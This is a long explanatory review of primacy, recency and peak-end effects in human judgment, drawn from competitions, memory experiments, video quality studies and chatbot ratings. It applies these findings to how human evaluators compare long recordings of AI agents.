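
### Piano competitions and the cost of going early

A rise in scores over a series could mean that judges favour late performers or that they penalise early ones. In *Does Order Distort Evaluation?*, Asakawa, Nakamuro and Yamaguchi (2026) studied Japan's largest piano competition, using records from 2004 to 2022 and a field experiment in 2023. A computer draws the playing order, and the performers learn it on the day. Five judges score each performance as it ends but may revise their scores later.

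The records cover about 390,000 entries and 1,067 judges. Asakawa and colleagues found that the first performer scored 0.117 standard deviations lower than those who played eleventh or later. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average pianist from the 50th percentile to about the 45th. Most of the penalty fell on the first three performers, and the last performer gained nothing. In classes of nine or fewer, the penalty was more than twice as large for almost every position.

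Asakawa and colleagues attribute the penalty to calibration. Early on, judges don't know how good the field is, so they avoid extreme scores and leave room for better performers. To test this, the researchers looked at classes with only one entrant, where judges have no later performers to leave room for. Pianists in these classes scored about 0.11 standard deviations higher than pianists who opened longer classes. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for measured differences between the two kinds of class. They found no sign that tiredness caused the order effect. Judges with more experience or better qualifications were affected about as much as the others.

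In the field experiment, the researchers told some judges how large the bias had been in past years. They found no strong evidence that this helped overall, although it may have removed about half of the penalty in the most advanced classes.

Studies of the Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium, where twelve finalists play over six days, two a day, found a similar disadvantage for early performers. Three studies, including *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* and one by Glejser and Heyndels (2001), used data from 11 or 12 contests between the 1950s and the 1990s. According to Asakawa and colleagues' review, all three found that finalists who played on the first day were at a disadvantage, as was the first of the two to play each day. The studies cover only about 140 performers. Because the jury does not publish individual scores, they also cannot show how each judge's standards changed.

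In *Serial Position Effect in Group Decision-Making*, Bindas, Kontek and colleagues (2025) imitated a music jury by having students rank landscape photographs twice, with the photographs shown in a different order each time. Each experiment had only 11 to 19 students, so the rankings could easily have changed for reasons other than the order.

### Contests in which the first gained

In the technical challenge of *The Great British Bake Off*, contestants all follow the same recipe and put their dishes in randomly assigned spots on a table. The judges taste the dishes in order, without knowing who made them, and then rank them. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges favoured the first dish, but found no advantage for the last. The researchers had expected the last dish to score higher, according to Villanova University's *Sweetest of Studies*.

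*Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* (2025) covers 14 seasons of the Bakeoff. In an episode with ten dishes, being tasted first improved a dish's ranking by about one place and made it 14 to 15 percentage points more likely to finish in the top half. After the first dish, position made no significant difference. The researchers found a similar pattern in 13 seasons of the show from six other countries.

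Arai and Okazawa (2025) found an advantage for the first act in two Japanese television comedy contests. Ten acts perform for about five or six minutes each, in an order drawn by lottery. After each act, 100 audience members vote on whether it deserves to be broadcast, and they can approve as many acts as they like. Compared with acts in the middle, the first act's share of the vote was about 9.3% higher and the last act's about 3.1% higher. Going first raised the chance of a top-five place by about 20%, and going last by about 5%.

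Arai and Okazawa also suggest calibration as the reason. According to Osaka Metropolitan University's summary, the first act tends to get a default evaluation, which can be an advantage when many contestants win. In the comedy contests, half the acts win, and judges may approve by default. In the piano competition, where 35% to 45% of entrants in most classes go through, caution seems to lower early scores. This is plausible, but calibration can then explain either a gain or a loss for the first performer. To test it properly, researchers would have to establish what judges do by default before looking at the results.

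Calibration is also less relevant to a pairwise vote than to separate ratings. An evaluator who scores recording A out of ten before watching B has to guess how good B might be, while one who only chooses between them can wait until they have seen both.

### What seems to decide the direction

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of a first or last advantage.

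| Study | What people judged | Options in a series | When they gave a verdict | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh | Musical excerpts with equal average ratings | 2 | After both | Second gained if pleasant, first if unpleasant |
| Carney and Banaji | Bubble gum | 2 | After both | First gained in rushed choices only |
| Mantonakis and colleagues | Identical wines | 2 to 5 | At the end | First gained; last also gained in longer series, among knowledgeable tasters |
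| Bruine de Bruin | Songs and figure skating | Many | After each act or at the end | Ratings rose with position |
| Asakawa and colleagues | Piano performances | Varied | After each performance, open to revision | First three lost |
| Reimão and colleagues | Baked dishes | About 10 | At the end | First gained |
| Arai and Okazawa | Comedy acts | 10 | After each act | First gained most, last a little |

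In the repeated-comparison model and the wine experiment, late options are more likely to gain when the series is longer. But the Bake Off judges tasted up to about ten dishes and still favoured only the first, so the length of the series alone does not determine which position gains.

The attractiveness of the options matters in both Koh's experiment and the direction-of-comparison account. Contests are a poor test of its effect because they seldom include many bad performers. Attractiveness also can't explain why listeners preferred the second of two pleasant excerpts while tasters preferred the first of two pleasant wines. Perhaps the excerpts really differed, so listeners had something new to notice in the second, whereas the wines gave tasters no reason to abandon their first choice. If so, evaluators might lean towards the first of two nearly identical outputs, but towards the second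 when both are good and clearly different. None of these experiments tested that directly.

The timing of the verdict also does not determine whether going first or last helps. When scores were given after each act, late skaters and the first comedians gained, while early pianists lost.

It may matter more whether people can look at the earlier options again. In *Order matters*, Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione (2020) had 92 people rate foods, films and music albums, then browse small sets of them and pick a favourite from each. In one experiment, each item disappeared for good when the next one appeared. People were then about 1.5 percentage points less likely to pick their highest-rated item for each position later it appeared. Hu and colleagues suggest that an item seems better each time a person mentally compares it with a new one and prefers it, so a good item benefits more often if it appears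 early.

In another experiment, all the items reappeared together before the choice, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of position. People could now look at the items in any order, and the researchers did not track their eyes, so order may still have mattered.

In a third version, people could reopen any item by clicking on it, but only one at a time. They did so in 12% of trials, and the effect of position remained, at about 2 percentage points per position. Finding the right minute in a 20-minute recording takes much longer than reopening a picture, so evaluators who have a replay button may seldom use it, and their verdicts could still depend on which recording they watched first.

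## Does waiting between the two, or before the verdict, change which one wins?

An evaluator may watch recording A before lunch and recording B after it, or watch both in one afternoon and decide the next morning. In 1959 the psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell proposed that a gap between two messages would help the second, while a delay after both would help the first.

LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes an experiment that tested this with the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer. Researchers edited the transcript so that all the plaintiff's material formed one long block and all the defendant's formed another. People heard the blocks back to back or a week apart, and gave their judgment straight away or after another week.

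### How forgetting could pick the winner

In Miller and Campbell's model, a block has its full influence on a person's opinion just after they hear it. The influence then fades, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it levels off. The first block's influence levels off slightly higher than the second's. When the person gives an opinion, it leans towards whichever block has more influence left.

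A simple formula with this shape is:

influence = *a* + (1 − *a*) × e<sup>−*t*/2</sup>

Here *t* is the number of days since the person heard the block and *a* is the floor, set at 0.3 for the first block and 0.2 for the second. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. After seven days, e<sup>−3.5</sup> is about 0.03, so the first block has 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.32 of its influence left. The four schedules give the following results.

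| Gap between blocks | Delay before verdict | Influence of first | Influence of second | Which side leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| 7 days | None | 0.32 | 1.00 | Second, by 0.68 |
| None | 7 days | 0.32 | 0.22 | First, by 0.10 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 0.30 | 0.22 | First, by 0.08 |

The results LibreTexts gives for the first three schedules match this pattern. Neither side had an advantage when there was no waiting, the second did when a week separated the two sides, and the first did when people heard both sides together and judged a week later. When a week separated the sides, people also remembered much more about the second.

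The two advantages in the table depend on different assumptions. The second block leads after a gap because people have had a week to forget the first. The first block leads after a delayed verdict only because of its higher floor. If both floors were 0.2, the third schedule would end in a tie and the second block would keep a tiny lead in the fourth. Steven M. Smith's encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* mentions that the first message may interfere with how people process the second, which is one reason to expect the first to have an edge. But the higher floor is still an extra assumption, and it later caused problems for the model.

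### A second test

Chester Insko tested the model again in 1964. Longer gaps between the two sides increased the second side's advantage (the recency effect), and delaying the measurement of opinion reduced it. Both results fit the model. In the illustration, the second block's lead after a week's gap falls from 0.68 to 0.37 if the person waits one day before answering, and disappears after about four days. But Insko found no advantage for the first side on the schedules where the model predicted one.

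So a gap between the two sides helped the second one in both experiments, but only Miller and Campbell found an advantage for the first side after a delayed verdict. Timing may also matter less than the state of the audience. Smith's entry cites evidence from Duane Wegener and colleagues that people who are motivated and able to think about a message tend to favour the first one, while people who lack the motivation or the ability tend to favour the last. An evaluator's order bias might therefore reverse between their first and twentieth comparisons of the day, even with the same timing.

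### Keeping the impression and losing the details

Smith's entry also reports that memory on its own did not strongly predict how much a message persuaded people. This makes more sense if people form an opinion while they listen and then keep it than if they base it on the arguments they can remember. Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, distinguished these two ways of reaching a judgment. In an online task, people update an impression as each piece of information arrives, while in a memory-based task they have to form a judgment afterwards from whatever they can recall. Memory-based judgments correlate with what people remember, so someone who recalls mostly good things gives a good rating. Online judgments usually have little relation to what people remember.

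An evaluator who knows that a verdict is coming will probably judge online, forming an impression and updating it as they watch. They might think "quick" as agent A opens the receipts, "careless" when it misreads a date, and "decent, but needs checking" by the end. A day later they may have forgotten which date it was but still think that A needs checking. Someone who watched the same recording to learn how the software works, and was only later asked how good the agent was, would have no such impression ready. They would have to judge from what they could remember of the recording, so an error they had forgotten would not affect their verdict.

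Online judgment also has support outside laboratory studies of word lists and transcripts. In *The Responsive Voter*, Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995) found that people update their overall evaluation of a political candidate as they react to each campaign message. They concluded that this describes voters better than a memory-based model.

There are good reasons to doubt that evaluators work purely online, relying only on the impressions they form as they read. If they did, breaks would do little harm, because the impression of A would survive the wait. Wang and Wyer (2002), in *Comparative Judgment Processes*, asked some participants to describe two products separately, which led them to form an overall impression of each. When these participants later said which product they preferred, they compared the individual features they could still recall instead of simply comparing their two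 impressions.

This is the closest of these experiments to a pairwise comparison, although product information is much shorter than a 20-minute recording. The result also makes sense, because two impressions of "decent" do not settle which agent was better, and the evaluator has to go back to what each one did. A close choice may therefore depend most on the details, even though the evaluator has forgotten half of them by then.

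Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues (2011), in *Now I like it, now I don't*, found that memory can matter even in a task designed for online judgment. Their participants rated lists of words for pleasantness and then recalled the words. The researchers varied where an unpleasant word appeared. When participants did another task between the list and their overall rating, they were less likely to recall an unpleasant word that had come last, and it lowered their rating less. The delay came after the whole list, so it could not have interfered with any impression participants formed while the words were appearing.

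Researchers also dispute how to measure whether judgment depends on memory. Much of the evidence that it doesn't comes from experiments that asked people to recall the original information and found that their recall did not match their judgments. *Does Memory Affect Judgment?* (Moser, 1992) compared this kind of recall test with one based on what people themselves brought to mind. The second test showed a link that the recall test missed, so judgments may depend on memory more often than the older experiments suggested.

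An evaluator who takes a break between recordings probably remembers a general impression of A and, for a while, both a general impression and plenty of detail from B.

### How fast do people forget films and stories?

Evaluators rarely wait a week, so what they forget within minutes, hours or a day matters more. In *Effects of memory cue and interest in remembering and forgetting of gist*, Hu and Yang (2023) showed 29 people 36 film clips in one session. Each clip lasted about 24 seconds, for a total of about 15 minutes. Participants were tested after ten minutes, a day and a week, each time on a different third of the clips. Some questions were about the gist, such as what a couple in the clip were doing, and others were about details, such as the colour of a girl's sweater. Each question had three answer choices, so someone who remembered nothing would still get about a third right by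 guessing.

The table averages the results across the experiment's conditions. The figures for "known" exclude lucky guesses, on the assumption that people either knew an answer or picked one of the three at random.

| Time since viewing | Gist, correct | Gist, known | Details, correct | Details, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 82% | 73% | 62% | 43% |
| 1 day | 74% | 61% | 54% | 31% |
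| 1 week | 63% | 44% | 46% | 19% |

By this estimate, people did not know the answers to more than half of the questions about details after ten minutes. They had forgotten some of those details and surely never noticed others, such as the sweater. Over the next day, they lost about a sixth of the gist and about a quarter of the details they had known at ten minutes.

Whether details fade faster than gist depends partly on how researchers measure forgetting. Hu and Yang did not subtract guesses when they calculated it, and on their measure people lost about a quarter of both over the week. Forgetting also depended on what people had in mind while watching. Before each clip, participants saw a short label that named either its main event ("couple fighting") or a detail ("white piano"). They forgot gist more slowly after a main-event label and details more slowly after a detail label. Evaluators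 who know beforehand to look for wrong totals might therefore remember such errors for longer, though nobody in this experiment was judging quality.

The evidence from spoken stories is clearer. *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall* (Sacripante, Logie and colleagues, 2022) describes three experiments with 232 people, who listened to two stories of about 26 seconds each and were asked to retell them. Over a month, listeners forgot minor details faster than the main events. Retelling the stories during that month helped them remember both.

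People who watch longer films remember a surprising amount. In *Predicting episodic memory formation for movie events* (2016), Tang, Singer and colleagues showed 41 people a 42-minute episode of the television thriller *24*, about as long as two 20-minute recordings together. In six sessions between 15 minutes and a year later, viewers saw brief shots and said whether each came from that episode or the next one, which they had not seen. They were right 86% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Another group, tested only once, scored 79%, so the repeated testing helped a little. Even after a year, viewers in the main experiment placed three out of four single frames correctly. In *They saw a movie* (2007), people who had watched a 27-minute film without trying to memorise it also remembered many of its events months later.

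Evaluators may remember less than these results suggest. Recognising a shot is much easier than recalling it unprompted, and an evaluator choosing between two agents usually gets no prompts. Thrillers are also easier to remember than spreadsheets. Tang and colleagues' viewers did better on shots with action, and Hu and Yang's participants remembered more of the clips that interested them.

The general shape of Miller and Campbell's curve holds for film. In *The episodic engram transformed*, recognition of a documentary was high after a few hours, lower after some weeks, and about as low after some months. There is less evidence about the first hour, and forgetting may work differently over minutes than over days. *Accessing Real-Life Episodic Information from Minutes versus Hours Earlier* (2016) points out that people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure needed to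 form new memories of events, can still use what they heard several minutes ago in a conversation. After a short break, an evaluator might therefore rely on a different kind of memory than they would the next day.

### A lunch break or a night's sleep

Miller and Campbell's model needs one change before it can apply to AI outputs. In a lawsuit, each block supports one side, so giving a block more influence helps that side. A recording of an agent shows whatever the agent did, good or bad. If a break leaves the evaluator with more detail about B, those details help B if they are good and hurt it if they are bad. Sensation weighting predicts the same reversal between good and poor pairs for gaps of a few seconds.

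With the illustrative numbers, an evaluator who watches A on Monday and B on Tuesday, then decides immediately, gives B an extra influence of 0.28. Waiting until Wednesday to decide cuts this to 0.13. Watching both on Monday and deciding on Tuesday leaves A ahead by only 0.04. A one-hour lunch break between the recordings puts B ahead by just 0.01, but that is because influence takes days to fade in the chosen formula. If evaluators lose many details within minutes, as may have happened with Hu and Yang's clips, an hour could matter much more.

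A long break between the two recordings followed by an immediate verdict is therefore the schedule to avoid. It makes the two memories as unequal as possible, and the model's prediction for this schedule has better experimental support than its other prediction. An evaluator who needs a rest could take it before starting a pair.

An evaluator who decides the next day remembers A and B more equally, but only because they have forgotten parts of both. If A and B differ in one small error, such as a total copied from the wrong month, the evaluator may have forgotten it and have to guess. They would forget less during a pause of a few minutes. Aldrovandi and colleagues' results with word lists suggest that such a pause might also reduce the effect of a blunder at the very end of B, though no one in these experiments compared two long recordings with and without one.

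## Which parts of a long output does the overall verdict reflect?

An evaluator has to combine the good and bad stretches of a 20-minute recording into one verdict. Under the peak-end rule, that verdict depends largely on the most intense moment and the last one, rather than on every minute equally. In a related finding, called duration neglect, the length of an experience has little effect of its own on how people rate it afterwards.

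### Film clips and cold water

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short film clips without a plot. Six of the test clips were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each had a short version and one about three times as long, with lengths ranging from 21 to 125 seconds. The students moved a knob while watching to show how good or bad they felt, then rated the whole clip as soon as it ended.

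The table shows the correlation between these overall ratings and different features of the clips, averaged across students. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Feature of the clip | Pleasant clips | Unpleasant clips |
|---|---|---|
| Most extreme moment (peak) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Last 10 seconds (end) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and end together | 0.78 | 0.69 |
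| Length | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Length, after accounting for peak and end | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Students did rate the longer versions of the unpleasant clips as worse, but this seems to be because they felt worse the longer they watched. Once the researchers had accounted for how students felt at the peak and the end, length explained almost nothing more about the ratings. Students rated the longer versions of two pleasant clips slightly lower. They gave a 33-second clip of a puppy playing with a flower about 33 points out of 100, and a 100-second version about 30. Their mood had stayed above neutral almost to the end of the long version, so if they had been adding up pleasant moments, they would have rated it higher.

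The evidence for a special role of endings is weaker. Most of the unpleasant clips felt worse as they went on, so the peak often came near the end and the two measures correlated at 0.91. After accounting for the peak, the end did not help predict the ratings of unpleasant clips, though it still helped a little with the pleasant ones.

In a second experiment, 96 other students watched the same clips and ranked them at the end of the session. Half knew beforehand that they would rank the clips. In that group, the correlation between the length of an unpleasant clip and how badly it ranked was 0.24, compared with 0.12 among those who found out only afterwards. Evaluators of AI outputs usually know that they will have to give a verdict, so they may give somewhat more weight to how long a problem lasted than people who judge purely from memory.

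A second study from the same year is closer to a pairwise comparison. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 men put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the hand stayed in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand did the same, then stayed in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The men then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 chose the long one.

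The researchers counterbalanced the order of the trials, and order made no difference to the choices, but the way the long trial ended did affect them. Of the 21 men whose discomfort clearly eased in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 men split almost evenly. Just over half of all the men correctly said the long trial had lasted longer, but their answers had little to do with their choices. An evaluator who behaved the same way might prefer a recording with five extra minutes of small mistakes at the end to the same recording without them.

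An evaluator watching an agent sort receipts is an observer, and observers can show the same pattern as the people who go through an experience. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study by Redelmeier and Kahneman of patients having a colonoscopy, a bowel examination that took between 4 and 69 minutes. Patients reported their discomfort every minute and rated the whole procedure afterwards. Their ratings mostly followed the worst and final moments, and so did the ratings of the doctor and nurse, who had not seen the patients' reports. This is some of the best evidence that the pattern extends to events as long as a 20-minute recording, although the staff were judging a patient's pain, not the quality of anyone's work.

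### Would a plain average do as well?

An experiment that Varey and Kahneman published in 1992 shows how hard it can be to tell the peak-end rule from simpler rules. Participants read series of discomfort ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though it added five more minutes of discomfort.

If people had added up the discomfort, they would have found the longer series worse, with a total of 19 against 15. The peak-end rule correctly predicts that people found the shorter series worse, since the average of its worst and last ratings is 8, against 6 for the longer one. But the average of all the ratings predicts this too, at 5 for the shorter series and 4.75 for the longer one. The result is therefore evidence against adding, but it doesn't show that people ignored the middle ratings.

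*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and people's overall evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). Peak-end scores therefore account for about a third of the variation in the evaluations (0.58² ≈ 0.34). They predicted the evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the trend did, and the effect of duration was close to zero. But the plain average of the whole experience predicted the evaluations about as well as peak-end scores did.

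Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average feeling during each clip and found that it added no new information. In two studies of couples' daily lives, Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt's *Recalling Experiences* found that people's average momentary satisfaction with their relationship best described their later judgments, though some other summaries were almost as good.

In ordinary experiences, the peak, the end and the average are usually correlated. If an agent struggles with a task for 20 minutes, its worst moment, its ending and its average performance will probably all be bad. A low rating would fit all three, so it would be impossible to tell which one the evaluator had used.

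The last part of an experience may also affect the overall verdict more when people see it as an ending. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment by Fredrickson in which people talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. People's overall verdict closely matched how they had felt during the last session if they believed it was the end of the relationship, but not if they expected to meet again another day, even though the session was just as recent. Evaluators might likewise give more weight to the last minute of a run if the agent had finished than if a time limit cut it off.

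One more general explanation is that some moments count for more because they are easier to remember. Aldrovandi, Poirier and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective Evaluations of Sequences*, found that ratings of word lists depended on where an unpleasant word appeared and on how easy it was to recall. Extreme moments stand out and recent ones are still fresh, so both may come to mind first when someone gives a verdict.

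### Moving the same fault within a video

Researchers can separate the effect of a fault's position from the effect of overall quality by putting the same fault in different places. Television engineers did this in the 1990s, when digital compression was starting to produce video whose quality changed from moment to moment.

Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement of scene-dependent quality variations in digitally coded television pictures*, asked viewers to rate the quality of 30-second clips. Ratings were typically about half a point lower on a five-point scale when identical faults appeared in the last 10 seconds instead of the first 10. The average quality of the clips can't explain this recency effect. The researchers thought it probably came from the short span of working memory. Hands and Avons (2001), in *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television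 picture quality*, studied the same question with faults that varied in both strength and length.

Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, tried to describe the effect with a formula. Their participants rated the quality of a three-minute video continuously as they watched. They also gave overall ratings to segments of the same material lasting 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds. The model for deriving the overall ratings from the continuous ones combines weights that fade exponentially with a non-linear average.

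Fading weights have the form

*w* = e<sup>−*a*/*τ*</sup>

where *a* is how many seconds before the end a moment occurred and *τ* is the time constant. A moment that is *τ* seconds old at the end of the video has about 37% of the weight of the final moment. To compare parts of a video, one adds up the weights in each part and divides by the total. With a time constant of 26 seconds, the shares are as follows.

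| Length of video | Share of first 10 seconds | Share of last 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 22% | 47% |
| 60 seconds | 5% | 35% |
| 3 minutes | 0.05% | 32% |
| 20 minutes | Practically 0 | 32% |

With equal weights, the first and last 10 seconds of a 60-second clip would each get about 17% of the total weight. With fading weights, the last 10 seconds count nearly seven times as much as the first 10.

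The first row can be compared with the half-point difference in the 1995 experiment. Suppose a fault lowers the quality of 10 seconds of a 30-second clip by two points. It would lower the overall rating by 0.43 points if it came at the start and 0.93 if it came at the end, which is also a half-point difference. The two-point fault is an assumption, so this shows only that fading on this scale could produce an effect of about that size.

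A non-linear average can also give strong faults more weight than mild ones. One method raises the size of the fault at each moment to a power, averages the results and takes the corresponding root. Suppose one 60-second clip has a constant fault of size 1, while another has a fault of size 4 for 15 seconds and none for the rest. The plain average is 1 for both. With a power of 3, the first clip still scores 1, but the second scores the cube root of 0.25 × 64, which is about 2.5.

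The same calculation produces something close to duration neglect. If the severe fault lasts 30 seconds instead of 15, the score rises by only 26%, from 2.5 to about 3.2. People could therefore use the whole video in some way and still seem to judge it by its worst moment, with little regard for how long that moment lasted.

### Why a constant from short clips may fail at 20 minutes

With a time constant of 26 seconds, the last minute of a 20-minute recording would have 90% of the weight, and the last two minutes 99%. An agent could delete the user's receipts at minute 3 with no visible effect on the verdict. Even the mistake at minute 18 in the earlier example would hardly count. This is not believable, because an evaluator who noticed the deletion would surely remember it.

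The time constant might instead grow with the length of the recording. For a three-minute video, 26 seconds is about a seventh of the total. A seventh of 20 minutes is just under three minutes, and with that constant the last minute would have 29% of the weight instead of 90%. We can't tell from clips of three minutes or less whether a fixed or a proportional constant is closer to the truth, or whether exponential fading still describes how people judge a 20-minute recording.

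Some evidence comes from longer videos. In *Continuous quality assessment of digitally-coded television pictures*, Aldridge, Hands and colleagues (1998) had people watch 24-minute videos, rate the quality continuously and give an overall rating at the end. The worst moments had a disproportionate influence on the overall rating, but how long they lasted had relatively little. This fits the idea that people judge by the peak and neglect duration. If only the last two minutes counted, the result would be surprising unless the worst moments happened to fall there.

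The researchers also found no sign that the continuous ratings drifted or that viewers tired over the 24 minutes. But television programmes are more entertaining than most recordings of agents, and an evaluator whose attention slips towards the end may give the late part too little weight instead of too much.

Plain averages do well for video too. For *Study of Temporal Effects on Subjective Video Quality of Experience* (2017), Bampis, Li and colleagues showed 56 people videos of at least a minute on a phone. They made eight versions of each of 14 scenes, with different combinations of heavy compression and pauses for loading. Viewers moved a slider as they watched and gave an overall rating afterwards. The overall ratings often differed little between versions. The researchers suggest that recency and duration neglect could be the reason, since viewers saw more than 15 or 20 seconds of normal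 playback between the disruption and the rating.

But all except one of the versions were based on the same limited connection, so they may have been about equally good. The average slider rating for each video also tracked the overall ratings well. The researchers had not set out to move one identical fault from the start to the end, so their data are weaker evidence about position than the 1995 experiment.

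The slider ratings also dropped sharply when a video froze and recovered more slowly after it resumed. A rating at minute 8 can therefore reflect annoyance at something that happened at minute 7, and averaging such ratings gives the annoying event extra weight even if the peak-end rule doesn't apply.

### When the beginning counts for more

Some experiments that change the order of events find no advantage for the ending. Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, ran nine studies in which 569 people overall opened virtual boxes at a "garage sale" and saw the objects inside one at a time, each with a value. Every box had the same total value. In some boxes, the valuable objects were grouped at the beginning, middle or end, and in others they were spread evenly.

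When people judged the boxes soon afterwards, they strongly preferred boxes that began with the valuable objects and overestimated what those boxes were worth. They were also worse at remembering the value of each object in those boxes. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that people had attached the value to the box as a whole. An evaluator might similarly decide early on that an agent is good and then remember less about what it did.

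After a night's delay, people liked boxes with a cluster of valuable objects equally well wherever the cluster came. But those who had already judged the boxes on the first day kept their preference for early rewards. If this also happened with AI outputs, an evaluator who voted straight away and reviewed the vote the next morning would still favor outputs whose best parts came early.

These results seem to contradict the television experiments, in which late faults counted for more in immediate ratings. The tasks differ in too many ways to say why. Viewers of a 30-second clip reported how good the picture had been, while people at the garage sale learned what several boxes were worth. The television experiments also varied when something bad appeared, while the garage sale task varied when something good did. Evaluating a recording of an agent resembles both tasks, because the evaluator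 notices faults as they happen but is also learning how competent the agent is.

### Conversations with people and early chatbots

Several researchers have looked for position effects in conversations, but they used systems much weaker than today's or had people play the system. Most collected ratings of each turn and of the whole conversation, then checked which turns best predicted the overall rating.

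Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested four chatbots of up to about 2.7 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with one of them for six turns each. They marked every reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, or as none of these, and gave the chatbot scores from 1 to 5 at the end. Smith and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the final score rises with the rating of each turn when the other turns stay the same. Later turns generally counted for more, which they describe as a possible recency bias, meaning a bias towards the late part of the conversation.

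They had good reason to be cautious, because late turns could look important even if the workers had weighed all six replies equally. Every conversation opened with "Hi!" from the human, and the first replies were mostly greetings, which are little evidence of how good a chatbot is. Late turns might predict the final score better simply because the real conversation took place there. A worker's rating of the sixth reply may also reflect their opinion of the whole chat by then, and they gave the final score moments later.

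In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) also found that the end mattered more. They took 40 written dialogues in which one person recommended films to another, and had crowdworkers treat the recommender as a system. Five workers read each dialogue, rated three of the recommender's replies and then rated the whole dialogue on a new page. They report that a successful suggestion in the final turn had more weight than the turns before it, but give no figure for the difference.

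In this task, the last turn often contains the result, because the job is done once the user accepts a film suggestion. About 11% of the workers' comments mentioned success at the end, including one that praised the system for finally recommending a good film. Workers also rated many dialogues as satisfactory in which the recommender needed more than three exchanges to find a suitable film. This looks like duration neglect, though the workers may just have thought that a good film was worth a few more messages.

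The pattern reversed in a study of conversational search, where users get information by asking questions in a dialogue. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) collected 1,131 Chinese dialogues between users with real questions and people acting as the search system. They then used the ratings of individual turns to try to predict which of two dialogues a user had found more satisfying, using pairs that the same user had rated differently.

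Giving early turns more weight improved predictions slightly. With the users' own ratings of each turn, a plain average predicted the right dialogue in 86.6% of pairs, and an average weighted by position did so in 87.8%. With ratings from outside annotators, the figures were 66.5% and 68.0%. The dialogues averaged only about three agent replies, so "early" often meant the first of three replies.

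The disagreement between these studies may come more from the tasks than from memory. In a search, the first answer usually addresses the question that prompted the search, and later answers deal with follow-ups. In film recommendation, the last suggestion is the one the user leaves with. In casual chat, the opening is small talk. People who weighted each turn by its importance would produce a different pattern in each task, and each pattern could look like a primacy or recency effect within the conversation.

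The studies also differed in when people rated the turns. Smith and colleagues' workers rated each reply during the chat, whereas Chu and colleagues' users rated the turns after the dialogue had ended. Knowing how a dialogue turned out may change how someone sees its first answer.

None of these three studies moved the same good or bad reply to a different position, as the television engineers did with picture faults. That is harder in a conversation, because a reply from turn 2 may make no sense in turn 6. It would be easier with some recordings of agents. If an agent enters 20 unrelated receipts, a researcher could put the same misread date in the second or the nineteenth entry and change nothing else.

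### When the weights change the winner

Giving more weight to late events does not always change which output an evaluator chooses. Suppose an evaluator compares 20-minute recordings of two agents and would score each five-minute segment out of 5 if they judged it alone. Agent A scores 4, 4, 4 and 2, because it works well until it gets confused near the end. Agent B scores 2, 2, 4 and 4, because it starts badly and recovers. The table shows the overall scores under four rules.

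| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.5 | 3.0 | A |
| Late segments count more (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 3.2 | 3.4 | B |
| Early segments count more (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 3.8 | 2.6 | A |
| Average of the worst and last segments | 2.0 | 3.0 | B |

If later segments get more weight, A scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, and B scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. B wins even though its unweighted average is half a point lower. Whether that is a mistake depends on what happens in the last five minutes, such as whether A gives a wrong total or only takes longer to save the file.

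Weights that rise fairly gently toward the end are enough to change the winner from A to B. A leads by two points in each of the first two segments, the third is a tie, and B leads by two points in the last, so B wins whenever the last segment has more weight than the first two together. If the weights fade exponentially, this happens with any time constant below about 18 minutes. At that point, the four segments have shares of about 16%, 21%, 27% and 36%. Eighteen minutes is about 40 times as long as 26 seconds, so the winner could change even if people's weights faded far more slowly over 20 minutes than over a short clip.

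The result depends on the two agents having their bad stretches at different times. If B had scored 3, 3, 3 and 1 instead, it would have been a point behind A in every segment, and A would have won by one point with any weights that added up to 1.

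## How large are order effects when people compare AI outputs?

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of how people judge weights, wine, music and film clips. The few measurements that involve AI outputs suggest that order effects are small. When people read or heard two replies in turn, they chose the second slightly more often, by roughly 54 votes to 46 where they would otherwise have split evenly.

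### Spoken and written replies

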